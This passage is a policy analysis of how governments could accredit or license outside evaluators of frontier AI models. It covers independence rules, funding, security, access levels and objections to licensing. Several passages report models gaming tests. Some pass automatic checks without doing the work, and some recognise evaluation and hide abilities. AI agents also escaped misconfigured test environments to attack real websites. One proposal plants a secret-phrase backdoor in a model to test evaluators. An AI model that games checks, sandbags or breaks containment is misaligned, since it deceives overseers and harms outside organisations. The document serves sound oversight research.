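The non-profit applies first to UKAS, submitting a description of one test, its procedures for running and scoring that test, and its staff's qualifications. A lead assessor and a hired specialist watch the team run the test on an open-weight model, and a separate official decides whether to grant accreditation. The non-profit may then cite its accreditation in reports on that test, but it gets no better access to unreleased models. Two years later, UKAS finds on an annual visit that the non-profit has stopped checking its automatic scoring by hand. UKAS suspends the accreditation until the checks resume, and meanwhile the non-profit can go on testing without the accreditation mark.

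The second route would be accreditation by CAISI, assuming it had the money. The non-profit files its governance rules, its funding sources and the code for its test. CAISI's hackers run the code on a model they already know and compare the results with their own. This is a much better check than UKAS could make. Once accredited, the non-profit asks CAISI to negotiate access to a developer's next model and gets three weeks with it. It reports that the model is more dangerous than CAISI had found. The developer complains that the report was careless, and CAISI reviews the accreditation. The non-profit has no right of appeal unless Congress has written one into law.

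The third application goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The non-profit must submit a plan for assessing a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk, including biological weapons. Its ten hackers cannot do that assessment alone, so it can either hire subcontractors or work as one under a larger firm's licence. Getting its own licence would benefit it more than any other route, because the largest developers must retain a licensed verifier and give it access. It would also have the most to lose, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology has made its methods obsolete, and it could then no longer do the work that the law requires developers to buy.

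Under the board that Brundage and colleagues propose, a non-profit evaluator's staff would first qualify as cyber specialists. The non-profit would then apply for accreditation based on their credentials and its quality management. Accreditation would allow it to lead audits, but it could continue doing narrow technical work without it. If the board's inspectors later reviewed one of its finished audits and found that it had called a safeguard effective after two days of testing, the board could fine it or withdraw its accreditation. Without a supporting law, though, a developer could still hire it.

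If the non-profit could apply to only one body, it would probably choose CAISI, because three weeks with an unreleased model would be more useful to it than a certificate. The board would serve the non-profit's readers better, because its inspectors would re-examine finished audits and would not depend on developers' goodwill for access.

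## What an evaluator would have to prove

The laws and proposals broadly agree that evaluators should have skilled staff, sound methods, independence from the developer, good security and enough access to do the job. An accreditor could check security today with methods that other industries use, and could check much of an evaluator's independence if evaluators had to show it their contracts. Skill and methods are harder to check because there is often no way to know what the right test result would have been.

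### How far a result depends on the tester

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In some attempts the model cheated, for example by passing the automatic check without doing the work. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

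Neither rule is obviously right, because a model that cheats has shown neither that it can do the task nor that it can't. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether the promise applied would depend on the scoring rule alone. METR reported the whole range, but a less careful evaluator could have published only the lower figure, and most readers would have had no reason to doubt it. An accreditor could therefore require evaluators to report how much a result changes under their main choices, which is easier to check than whether each choice was correct.

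Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, told NPR that each step from a model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation. This is discouraging because many of the most worrying risks come from agents.

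A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability. An evaluator can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, if the developer gives it access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that reading this reasoning can help separate a refusal or an apparent failure from a real limit. But finding no such signs is weak evidence that the test result is reliable, since a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. An accreditor could check that an evaluator looks for test recognition, but not that it would always find it.

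We also have little evidence on whether competent evaluators agree with one another. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' industry body, has released a first framework for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It plans to find out whether assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. The second question matters more, because assessors can agree on a rating that doesn't reflect the risk. The forum is taking public comments until 21 December, so an accreditor could not yet rely on the framework.

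### What an accreditor could ask about methods

There is still little official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Kenya. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, advises third-party evaluators on how to plan automated tests, draw out a model's abilities, run the tests and find errors. It does not cover probing by experts or studies of how much a model helps people.

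NIST decided in 2025 that its draft standard on AI testing would not prescribe particular methods, because they were changing too fast. In reply, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. An accreditor could check evaluators against NIST's general framework or the network's narrower advice, but an evaluator could follow both and still use a poor test for biological weapons risks.

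Reporting standards are further along. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, so that outsiders can see what a test contained, how the evaluator ran it and how the result affected decisions. Staff of METR and SecureBio co-wrote it, so evaluators helped write the rules they would follow. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that other evaluators should be able to repeat the work where feasible. According to UK AISI, it would still let evaluators withhold hazardous material such as biological datasets. An accreditor could enforce rules like these now by reading a sample of past reports.

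The skill of an evaluator's staff is harder to check from documents. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act says most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies that build the models, so an accreditor could not simply favour people who have never worked for one. The accreditor would learn more by testing evaluators on a problem with a known answer.

### A proficiency test for evaluators

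Laboratories in many fields prove their skill on samples whose contents an organiser already knows, such as water with a known amount of lead added. Something similar seems possible for AI. The organiser could take an open-weight model, measure how well it performs a set of tasks, and then train it to fail those tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. It would give each evaluator the altered model but not the phrase.

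Suppose the original model completed 40% of the tasks. Each evaluator has two weeks and a fixed computing budget to find out what the altered one can do. The organiser scores each answer with the formula that laboratory comparisons commonly use:

z = (reported result − known result) ÷ allowed spread

If the reference result were 40% and the allowed spread were 5 percentage points, an evaluator that reported 36% would score −0.8 and pass. One that reported 22% would score −3.6 and fail, since laboratories normally treat any score beyond 3 in either direction as a failure. With 200 attempts, chance would produce a typical error of about 3.5 points, so the 5-point spread leaves a little room for legitimate differences in method.

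For dangerous abilities, the organiser should probably be stricter about low answers than high ones, because an evaluator that misses an ability may help to release a dangerous model, while one that exaggerates it causes delay and expense. The organiser could fail anyone scoring below −2 but tolerate scores up to 3.

Evaluators who mainly review documents need a different exercise. The organiser could write a fictional developer's safety report and supporting internal records, and plant errors in them, such as a test with too few attempts, a missing incident, or a conclusion that the data do not support. It would count the errors each reviewer found and the false alarms they raised, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get full marks.

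These exercises have limits. A skill that an organiser hides on purpose may be easier to uncover than one that a model fails to show for unknown reasons. Evaluators would also learn the organiser's tricks, so the samples would have to change often and stay secret. NIST has some of the right experience. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it launched a programme to evaluate models on blind datasets. That programme tests models, but an organiser of proficiency tests would also need to keep its material from the people and models it was testing. A good score would show only that an evaluator could find the kinds of thing the organiser had thought to hide, though that is still much more than an accreditor can learn from a CV.

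### Independence and the AEF-1 standard

The closest thing to an independence standard written for this field is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators and research organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND among the Forum's founders and reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

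Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must complete a checklist and disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including equity stakes. It must also have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used the standard. An accreditor could adopt much of it quickly, and assessors could start from the checklist.

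The most detailed criticism is Bak-Coleman's blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine. The checklist has a question on whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but none on recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

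In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that question required. A less scrupulous organization could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival's stake is a reason to check the assessment for harshness as well as leniency. Bak-Coleman's other complaints concern relatives' shares, donors'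 undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and an evaluator's wish for future access.

The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers many of these cases, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. An accreditor could close the gaps with specific questions and a look-back period. A four-year ban would probably deprive the field of too many skilled people. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a milder rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. A frontier evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer explain how a system works while someone else decided the report's conclusions.

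An accreditor could also insist on reading the evaluator's contracts, which outside critics cannot do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine twelve evaluation projects, but the contract terms were secret, so it had to rely on outward signs of independence and access. A developer would most likely exert influence through the clauses on payment, redaction and future work.

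### Who picks and who may publish

Developers still decide when to use outside evaluators and which ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to work with third parties if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Accreditation would not change such commitments.

The open letter that the evaluators published in September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further than rules for evaluators. It calls for:

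- evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, and that accept no payment contingent on their findings;
- several evaluators in each company, who may tell the public where they disagree;
- publication of findings and evidence, after a time-limited process for removing only sensitive material;
- protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
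- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data about customers and others.

An accreditor could hold an evaluator to the first condition and to part of the third, for instance by refusing to accredit anyone who signs away the right to disclose that a developer has cut text. The remaining requirements would bind developers, so they need a law, a contract or a public promise. Even the rule on signing away rights could backfire while accreditation is voluntary, because a developer could hire an unaccredited evaluator willing to give up that right.

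### Who pays

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a summary of a report by the news site Semafor. METR takes no fees, but the credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire limited audit would cost. Few non-profits could pay that much themselves, so the inquiry depended on free credits from the company it was investigating.

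METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack. Such a model might share their tendencies and overlook behaviour that a different model would flag. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having people read a sample of the records, or by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model. An accreditor could reasonably require one of these checks whenever an evaluator uses a developer's model to investigate that developer.

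| Who funds the evaluator | Pressure that remains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, by a flat fee | The evaluator wants to be hired again | A contract |
| The developer, by free credits and access | The developer can offer less next time | A contract |
| A pool paid for by developers | Evaluators may avoid offending the industry as a whole | Agreement among developers |
| A levy on developers | Legislators can cut it, and a few large payers may have influence | A law |
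| Government grants | Ministers' priorities | A public budget |
| Donations | Donors' opinions and investments | Willing donors |

Most of the American laws and bills go no further than requiring that an evaluator's fee not depend on the result. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor register, has pointed out that evaluators can still have a conflict of interest because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

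Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members. Five developers paying $2 million each would match CAISI's annual budget. The pool would protect an evaluator from any single client. But the forum belongs to the developers, so whoever distributes the money would have to be independent of the forum. Otherwise, developers could veto evaluators jointly instead of individually.

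A levy would do more to protect evaluators, since developers could not stop paying after a bad report. It would probably work best if someone other than the developer also assigned the evaluators, as in the Gujarat trial. With about ten frontier developers, random assignment would be simple to run, but it would sometimes send a team to a developer it did not know, or to one that employed a team member's spouse. An official would need the power to change such assignments.

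The European think tank interface wants the EU AI Office and member states to use grants and competitions to build a market for assessments. This funding would help new evaluators start, but it would make them depend on governments that also want AI investment.

Tech Policy Press calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient. Such funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members depend on the same few wealthy donors and exchange staff with the industry. Having the same donors does not prove that anyone softened a finding. Some of these donors fear AI disasters, so they might just as easily favour alarming results. An accreditor should know who an evaluator's donors are and what they own.

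An evaluator can also make itself less dependent on developers by doing other work. A Redwood Research staff member wrote in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". This is one organisation's account of itself, but an accreditor could ask every applicant how it would survive if the largest developer it works with stopped cooperating.

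### Keeping the model and the secrets in

Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. In some cases testers had misconfigured the test, so a model that should have stayed inside a simulation could reach real companies. Most discussion of evaluators' security had concerned leaks of the developer's secrets, but after these incidents an evaluator also has to show that its tests cannot harm people or organizations outside the test.

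An accreditor could already check whether a model can reach the internet from an evaluator's test environment. An assessor would set up a harmless server on the internet and have the evaluator run a program inside the test environment that tried to contact the server by every route open to the model. If the server received anything, the evaluator would fail. The evaluator should run the same check automatically before every test, because one changed setting can break the isolation. It should also keep full logs, have someone watching who can stop the run, and have a plan for warning anyone the model reaches. When a test takes place on the developer's systems, the contract should specify who does each of these things.

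For the developer's secrets, Hurel and colleagues provide the most useful structure. They distinguish seven security risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- compromised credentials;
- access that persists after it should have ended.

Their matrix pairs these with six types of access, from sending the model questions to reaching its internals, training data or computing infrastructure, and rates the severity of each combination. They assign each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

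An accreditor could use this to set stricter requirements for evaluators with deeper access. A ten-person group that only sends questions to a model would need good control of passwords and accounts, while a team that handles a model's internals would need far more. This would partly address the worry that security rules favour large consultancies. The taskforce held its workshops in late 2025, before the summer's incidents, and its categories mainly concern what people might do with their access. An accreditor would therefore have to add the containment checks itself.

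Charnock and colleagues point to another leak that technology cannot easily stop. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Separate teams would help, as METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows, but a group of ten people can form only a few.

### Why access limits what an evaluator can certify

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels. Black-box access means sending questions and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access adds the rest of those workings and the ability to train the model further. The last column of the table applies the levels to an evaluator that found no dangerous ability.

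| Level | Model and information | When it might be suitable | What a low score would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | Minor updates or low-risk models | Ordinary questioning did not reveal the ability |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capability | A determined search did not reveal it |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step-change, or a release that depends on the result | Further training did not reveal it either |

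If an evaluator tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen but gets only the public version, the model will refuse most questions and score close to zero. The evaluator will learn almost nothing about what the model knows. A version without refusals would give a far better answer, and developers can provide one even to an evaluator with only black-box access. Training the model on a few examples of the task might bring out still more of its ability. The same competent team could therefore honestly report three different results, depending on which version it tested.

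Time limits matter as much. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI normally needs longer than that even for a light round of automated testing. With so little time, an evaluator has to reuse old tests and has little chance to find its own mistakes.

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", so on their reading a developer might comply by giving only black-box access. They think developers could safely offer more access through controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, though these would take staff time. They also warn that secure enclaves, one of the more promising tools, still need every party to be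 online at once.

An accreditor cannot give anyone access to a model, but it can control what accredited evaluators claim. It could require each report to state the level of access, the number of days allowed and any requests the developer refused. It could also forbid evaluators from calling a model low-risk based on black-box tests alone. Even full access would not fix a bad test, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies.

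### Whether the evaluation covers the right thing

An evaluator could meet every criterion and still make no difference. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which accompanies CDT's survey of the American proposals, describes eight factors that effective assessment needs. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

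CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Accrediting the auditors would not have fixed this, because the law determined which tools they examined.

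## The case that licensing is premature or harmful, and the replies

Business groups have led the opposition to official recognition of AI evaluators, mostly in California, where legislators argued about it for two years. Some objections are about timing, since the field has no agreed standards and too few evaluators, though both may change. Others would apply at any time, because a licence can shut out capable people and give the public too much confidence in those who hold one. Starting with something weaker than a licence answers the objections about timing. Answering the others requires limits on what a licence does, even in a mature field.

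Some critics also conflate compulsory audits with licences for auditors. When the draft of the FRONTIER Act came out in June 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice said that its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, replied that doing without the verifiers would be riskier. NetChoice's complaint was about the audits. The draft's licences could have reduced the risk to trade secrets, because officials could have refused to license an evaluator with poor security.

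### No settled standard

In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote to legislators opposing AB 1405, the bill that created California's register of auditors. They called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked audit standards, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex work, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

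The associations wanted auditors to be "independent, standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certificates to confirm their expertise, legal consequences for misconduct and a duty of confidentiality, which comes close to describing a licensed profession. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) records their complaints that the bill would impose costly audits and that it lacked meaningful professional requirements. Both complaints can be true, since a weak register costs money and may still give buyers very little information.

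The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, wanted international bodies to write the standards. It pointed out that a joint committee of two such bodies, ISO and IEC, had already published more than 20 AI standards. But few of those would help an accreditor judge a test for dangerous abilities. Until better standards exist, the alliance preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system. It had in mind software that makes decisions about consumers, and using the same approach for frontier models would leave developers to evaluate their own work.

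The Chamber made a similar argument against California's SB 813, which concerns verification organisations. It said seven commissioners could not replace established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. A process that takes years cannot produce a test for this year's models, but it could produce rules on independence or record-keeping, which go out of date more slowly.

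Supporters answered that the Chamber had the order backwards. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, wrote that auditing is a new field that "needs structure and standards to grow", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The evidence for this is mixed. Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard on evaluator independence and the STREAM reporting standard without any government scheme, so voluntary practice can produce standards, but it has been less good at showing outsiders who follows them.

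The federal agency NTIA gave a more useful answer in 2024, recommending that auditors without agreed standards should "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation". This requires registration with published methods, the approach California has chosen. A government could go further and license evaluators on their independence, security and honesty in reporting, none of which depends on an agreed test.

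Licensing anyone as a good judge of whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable would be premature, and the FRONTIER Act's licence comes close to that. The Chamber's objection therefore applies more strongly to the federal bill than to the Californian bills it was written to stop. California's legislators also partly addressed the objection. The Business Software Alliance had warned that the field might not be ready by 2027. The final AB 1405, according to the text on CalMatters, starts in 2029 and excuses auditors from industry standards where no suitable ones exist.

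### A queue for too few evaluators

If the law makes developers hire licensed evaluators and few evaluators qualify, developers have to wait. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how severe the shortage can be. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information must meet 110 security requirements, and most of them need an approved outside assessor to confirm every three years that they do. In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need such an assessment. In autumn 2025, more than five years after the Pentagon published the first version of the programme, only about 80 organisations were approved to do them. If they split the work evenly, each would have to assess about 320 companies a year, or more than one every working day.

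Approval was slow partly because an assessment organisation had to pass a government check of its own security, and its assessors had to pass exams and background checks. A scheme for frontier AI evaluators would probably require at least as much.

Frontier evaluators would have far fewer customers, perhaps five under the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but each would need much more work. METR and Apollo Research each sent six people for their embedded assessments. If a full review needed a team that size for each of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, reviewing one developer would take 24 people and reviewing five would take 120. That is about four times the staff of Vals AI, one of the larger commercial firms. The licence would also exclude some of the people now available. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that developers would have to wait for reviews even if only a handful needed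 them.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, expected new markets to lead people "to pivot to fill the void", though it also thought the state should help by listing auditors in one place. Judging by CMMC, this can take more than five years when the entry requirements are strict and the start date keeps moving.

The Pentagon reduced the pressure in two ways that a frontier law could copy. It phased the duty in, with self-assessments from November 2025 and outside assessments for many contracts a year later. It also let assessment organisations begin work once it had authorised them, and gave them 27 months to gain full accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard. This is in effect a provisional licence. It lets assessors start sooner, but some early assessments are done by organisations that later fail to gain accreditation.

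The FRONTIER Act already requires developers to hire a verifier only when a licensed one has room for a client. One is too few to give developers a choice, or to let a licensor revoke a licence without stopping the whole scheme, so a law could wait until, say, three had room. The objection about the queue concerns only timing, and it disappears if developers remain free to hire unlicensed evaluators, as they are in California for everything except compliance audits.

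### Small groups and academics

The trade associations also thought that AB 1405 would create anti-competitive burdens. Economists have good evidence that licensing keeps people out of a trade. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas across American state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. Licensing reduced the number of people working in the occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

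Accountants are the closest comparison to AI auditors. American states began in the 1980s to require 150 hours of university credit for a licence, about a year more than an ordinary degree. John Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the states' different start dates to measure the effect. The number of new candidates fell by about 15%, strong candidates dropped out as well as weak ones, and the accountants who qualified under the new rule did no better in their careers than those who had not faced it.

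Licensing has sometimes worked, though. In the early twentieth century, some American states and cities began requiring licences for midwives while others did not. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Families could not easily tell a safe midwife from a dangerous one, and a mistake could kill. Frontier evaluators are similarly hard to judge, and their mistakes could also kill. But licensors knew a few practices that made midwives safer, such as washing their hands, and nobody yet has a comparably short list of practices for AI evaluators.

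These studies concern individuals with many customers, so the direction of the effect will probably carry over to organisations with a few, but the percentages will not. If getting and keeping a licence took the equivalent of two full-time staff, a ten-person research group would lose a fifth of its capacity and a global consultancy almost none. A university team that evaluates one model a year might not apply.

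The remedies follow from the research. Barrios studied a requirement for more classroom time, which seems to have tested persistence more than skill. A blind test on a model with hidden abilities would measure evaluators' skill and cost a small group less than obtaining a set of credentials. Accreditation for a single task would let a team of ten hackers qualify to run cyber tests without hiring biologists. Public money could cover application costs, as it does in Singapore, where applicants pay no fee. Even so, some good people would stay out, and a government should count that as a permanent drawback of licensing.

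### What an official seal does to trust

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models, partly because it covered only the largest models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". Critics of licensing fear that licensing evaluators would have the same effect. The credit rating agencies are the best evidence for this concern.

From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let American brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by a "nationally recognized" agency. Other regulators adopted the idea. SEC staff recognised agencies one by one, by letter, and no law defined the term until 2006. By 2000 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. All three rated Enron's debt as safe until four days before the company went bankrupt, and they kept their recognition.

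The agencies then rated the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received the top rating that year, 83% were later downgraded. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies.

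The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences". Investors needed ratings to comply with rules, so an agency could stay in business even if its ratings contained no information. The same would be true of an AI evaluator if its report protected a developer in court or allowed it to release a model, and the developer chose the evaluator. California's SB 813 would have created a similar arrangement in 2025, before the Legislature removed the legal protection.

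More competition might not help. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied what happened as Fitch, the smallest of the three major rating agencies, won business from the other two. The larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. This is a problem for supporters of a competitive market in verifiers, and for anyone who would shorten a queue by licensing more firms while developers still choose among them.

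Disclaimers like those California and Singapore attach to their schemes are a weak safeguard. Credit rating agencies also insisted that their ratings were only opinions, but federal agencies treated them as facts in their rules. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules.

The most serious reply is to tie the revocation of licenses to evaluators' results, as the FRONTIER Act does. The revocation rule has to be specific, because even with abundant data on defaults, nobody withdrew the rating agencies' recognition after Enron. If things go well, there will be no catastrophes to judge frontier evaluators by, so a licensor would need earlier signs of failure. It could repeat a sample of tests, or check whether another team with the same access found a dangerous ability that the licensed evaluator had missed. This work would require staff, and J.B. Branch of the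 consumer group Public Citizen said the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue violations.

The concern that licensing creates false confidence would justify three limits, however mature the field is. A licence should not give the developer immunity. Someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, at least for the most serious risks. And the licensor should re-examine finished work, as the PCAOB does for company auditors. A government that could not accept these limits would probably do better to leave evaluators unlicensed, because readers of their reports would then know to judge the evaluators for themselves.

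### Researchers left outside

Many useful findings about AI systems come from people no developer hired. At the October 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on security research law, said that existing legal protection covers tests of software security but does not clearly cover tests for discrimination, toxic content or other harmful output. The computer scientist Deb Raji added that auditors lack protection against retaliation.

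Licensing could make things worse for unlicensed researchers. Once a government has a list of qualified evaluators, a developer can more easily justify refusing everyone else. It could limit research access to licence holders, and argue in court that an unlicensed researcher who broke its terms of service had no legitimate reason to test the model.

Read literally, California's AB 1405 could restrict unpaid independent research. Its ban on unregistered covered audits applies to any "person", not only to someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which is how the law defines an AI auditor. The ban could therefore reach a university group that studied, without pay, whether a developer was following its safety framework and published the result. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and a court would have constitutional reasons to avoid such a reading, but a cautious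 university lawyer might still advise against the study. The agency could fix this with one sentence of regulation that confined the ban to audits done for payment or at the audited company's request.

Registration also brings legal risk to those who join. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization expected people harmed by an AI system to seek audits as evidence. Auditors could then become expert witnesses or even defendants, and lawyers could use their published procedures and stored documents to challenge their work. A large firm has insurance and lawyers for this. A small non-profit might decide that staying unregistered is safer and stop doing compliance work.

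The remedy is legal protection that does not depend on a licence. Many speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted a safe harbour, which could cover anyone who tests in good faith and discloses responsibly. The EU's Code already protects evaluators without requiring accreditation, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects only licensed verifiers. A legislature that wants licences should pass the safe harbour first or in the same law, because researchers will have less bargaining power once there are licence holders with an interest in keeping others out.

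### Conflicting state schemes

TechNet warned that developers working across state lines would face several sets of "best practices", some of them technically incompatible. The Business Software Alliance still opposed SB 813 in late August 2026, days before its final passage, because the bill would create a verification scheme specific to one state. In its 2025 letter, the alliance noted that federal policy had long favoured international standards over national ones, and argued that state standards were worse still.

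Conflicts can also arise within a single state. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, told legislators in 2025 that AB 1405 would probably create inconsistencies in who could perform audits and how, and might lead to overlapping oversight. The final law divides discipline between the board and the Government Operations Agency, so their roles are clearer but still overlap.

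A federal scheme would remove some of this duplication but leave a boundary problem that the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes. The June draft put the federal government in charge of model development and left model use to the states. The two are hard to separate because developers keep changing models after release and most consumer products are built on them. If a hospital company trained a frontier model further on patient records, an evaluator testing the result could not easily tell which government's rules applied to the evaluation.

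Accounting is a precedent for separate but compatible state licences. All American states use the same examination, and almost all let an accountant licensed in another state with equivalent rules practise without a second licence. For AI evaluators, a shared blind test could serve as the common examination, and each state could add its own conduct rules. SB 813's instruction to accept equivalent reports is a start, though it doesn't cover the evaluators themselves.

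The 150-hour rule spread partly because a state that kept a lower requirement risked making it harder for its accountants to be recognized in other states. Every state eventually adopted the requirement, which, on Barrios's evidence, reduced entry without improving quality. States that agree too early on criteria for AI evaluators could make the same mistake, which would be harder to undo than a mistake made by one state. Some variety among state schemes is useful while nobody knows which criteria work, provided that no evaluator needs several recognitions to do one job.

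### A scheme that starts small

A legislature could combine the replies by recognising evaluators in stages and setting a condition that must be met before each stage begins. California has registration, Singapore grants accreditation for 12 months, and the FRONTIER Act has licences, but none of them combines all three. The table shows one way to do so.

| Stage | Condition for starting | What the evaluator must do | What recognition adds |
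|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Publish its methods, funding and the terms on which developers give it access | Nothing that others may not do |
| Provisional accreditation for one task | The accreditor has a blind test with known answers | Pass the test and a security check | For 12 months, its report can count towards a developer's legal duty |
| Licence for audits the law requires | Accredited evaluators get similar results on the same model, and at least three have room for new clients | Open its finished work to inspection | Developers must choose, or an official must assign, a licence holder |

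Anyone could still test models and publish the results at every stage. An evaluator of cyber abilities might reach the third stage years before one that tests for loss of control, because cybersecurity already has professional testers to compare models with. Groups that review developers' safety reports might never reach the third stage. Careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions, so it may be better for these groups to stop at registration with strict rules on independence.

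Provisional arrangements tend to last. The SEC used informal letters to rating agencies to govern a large market for three decades before Congress replaced them. A staged law should therefore give provisional accreditation an end date that officials cannot extend indefinitely, and require them to explain publicly why a condition for the next stage has not been met. The conditions could also be too demanding. If accredited evaluators never agreed with one another, the third stage would never start, and developers would keep choosing their own evaluators under a scheme that looked official.

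### The cost of waiting

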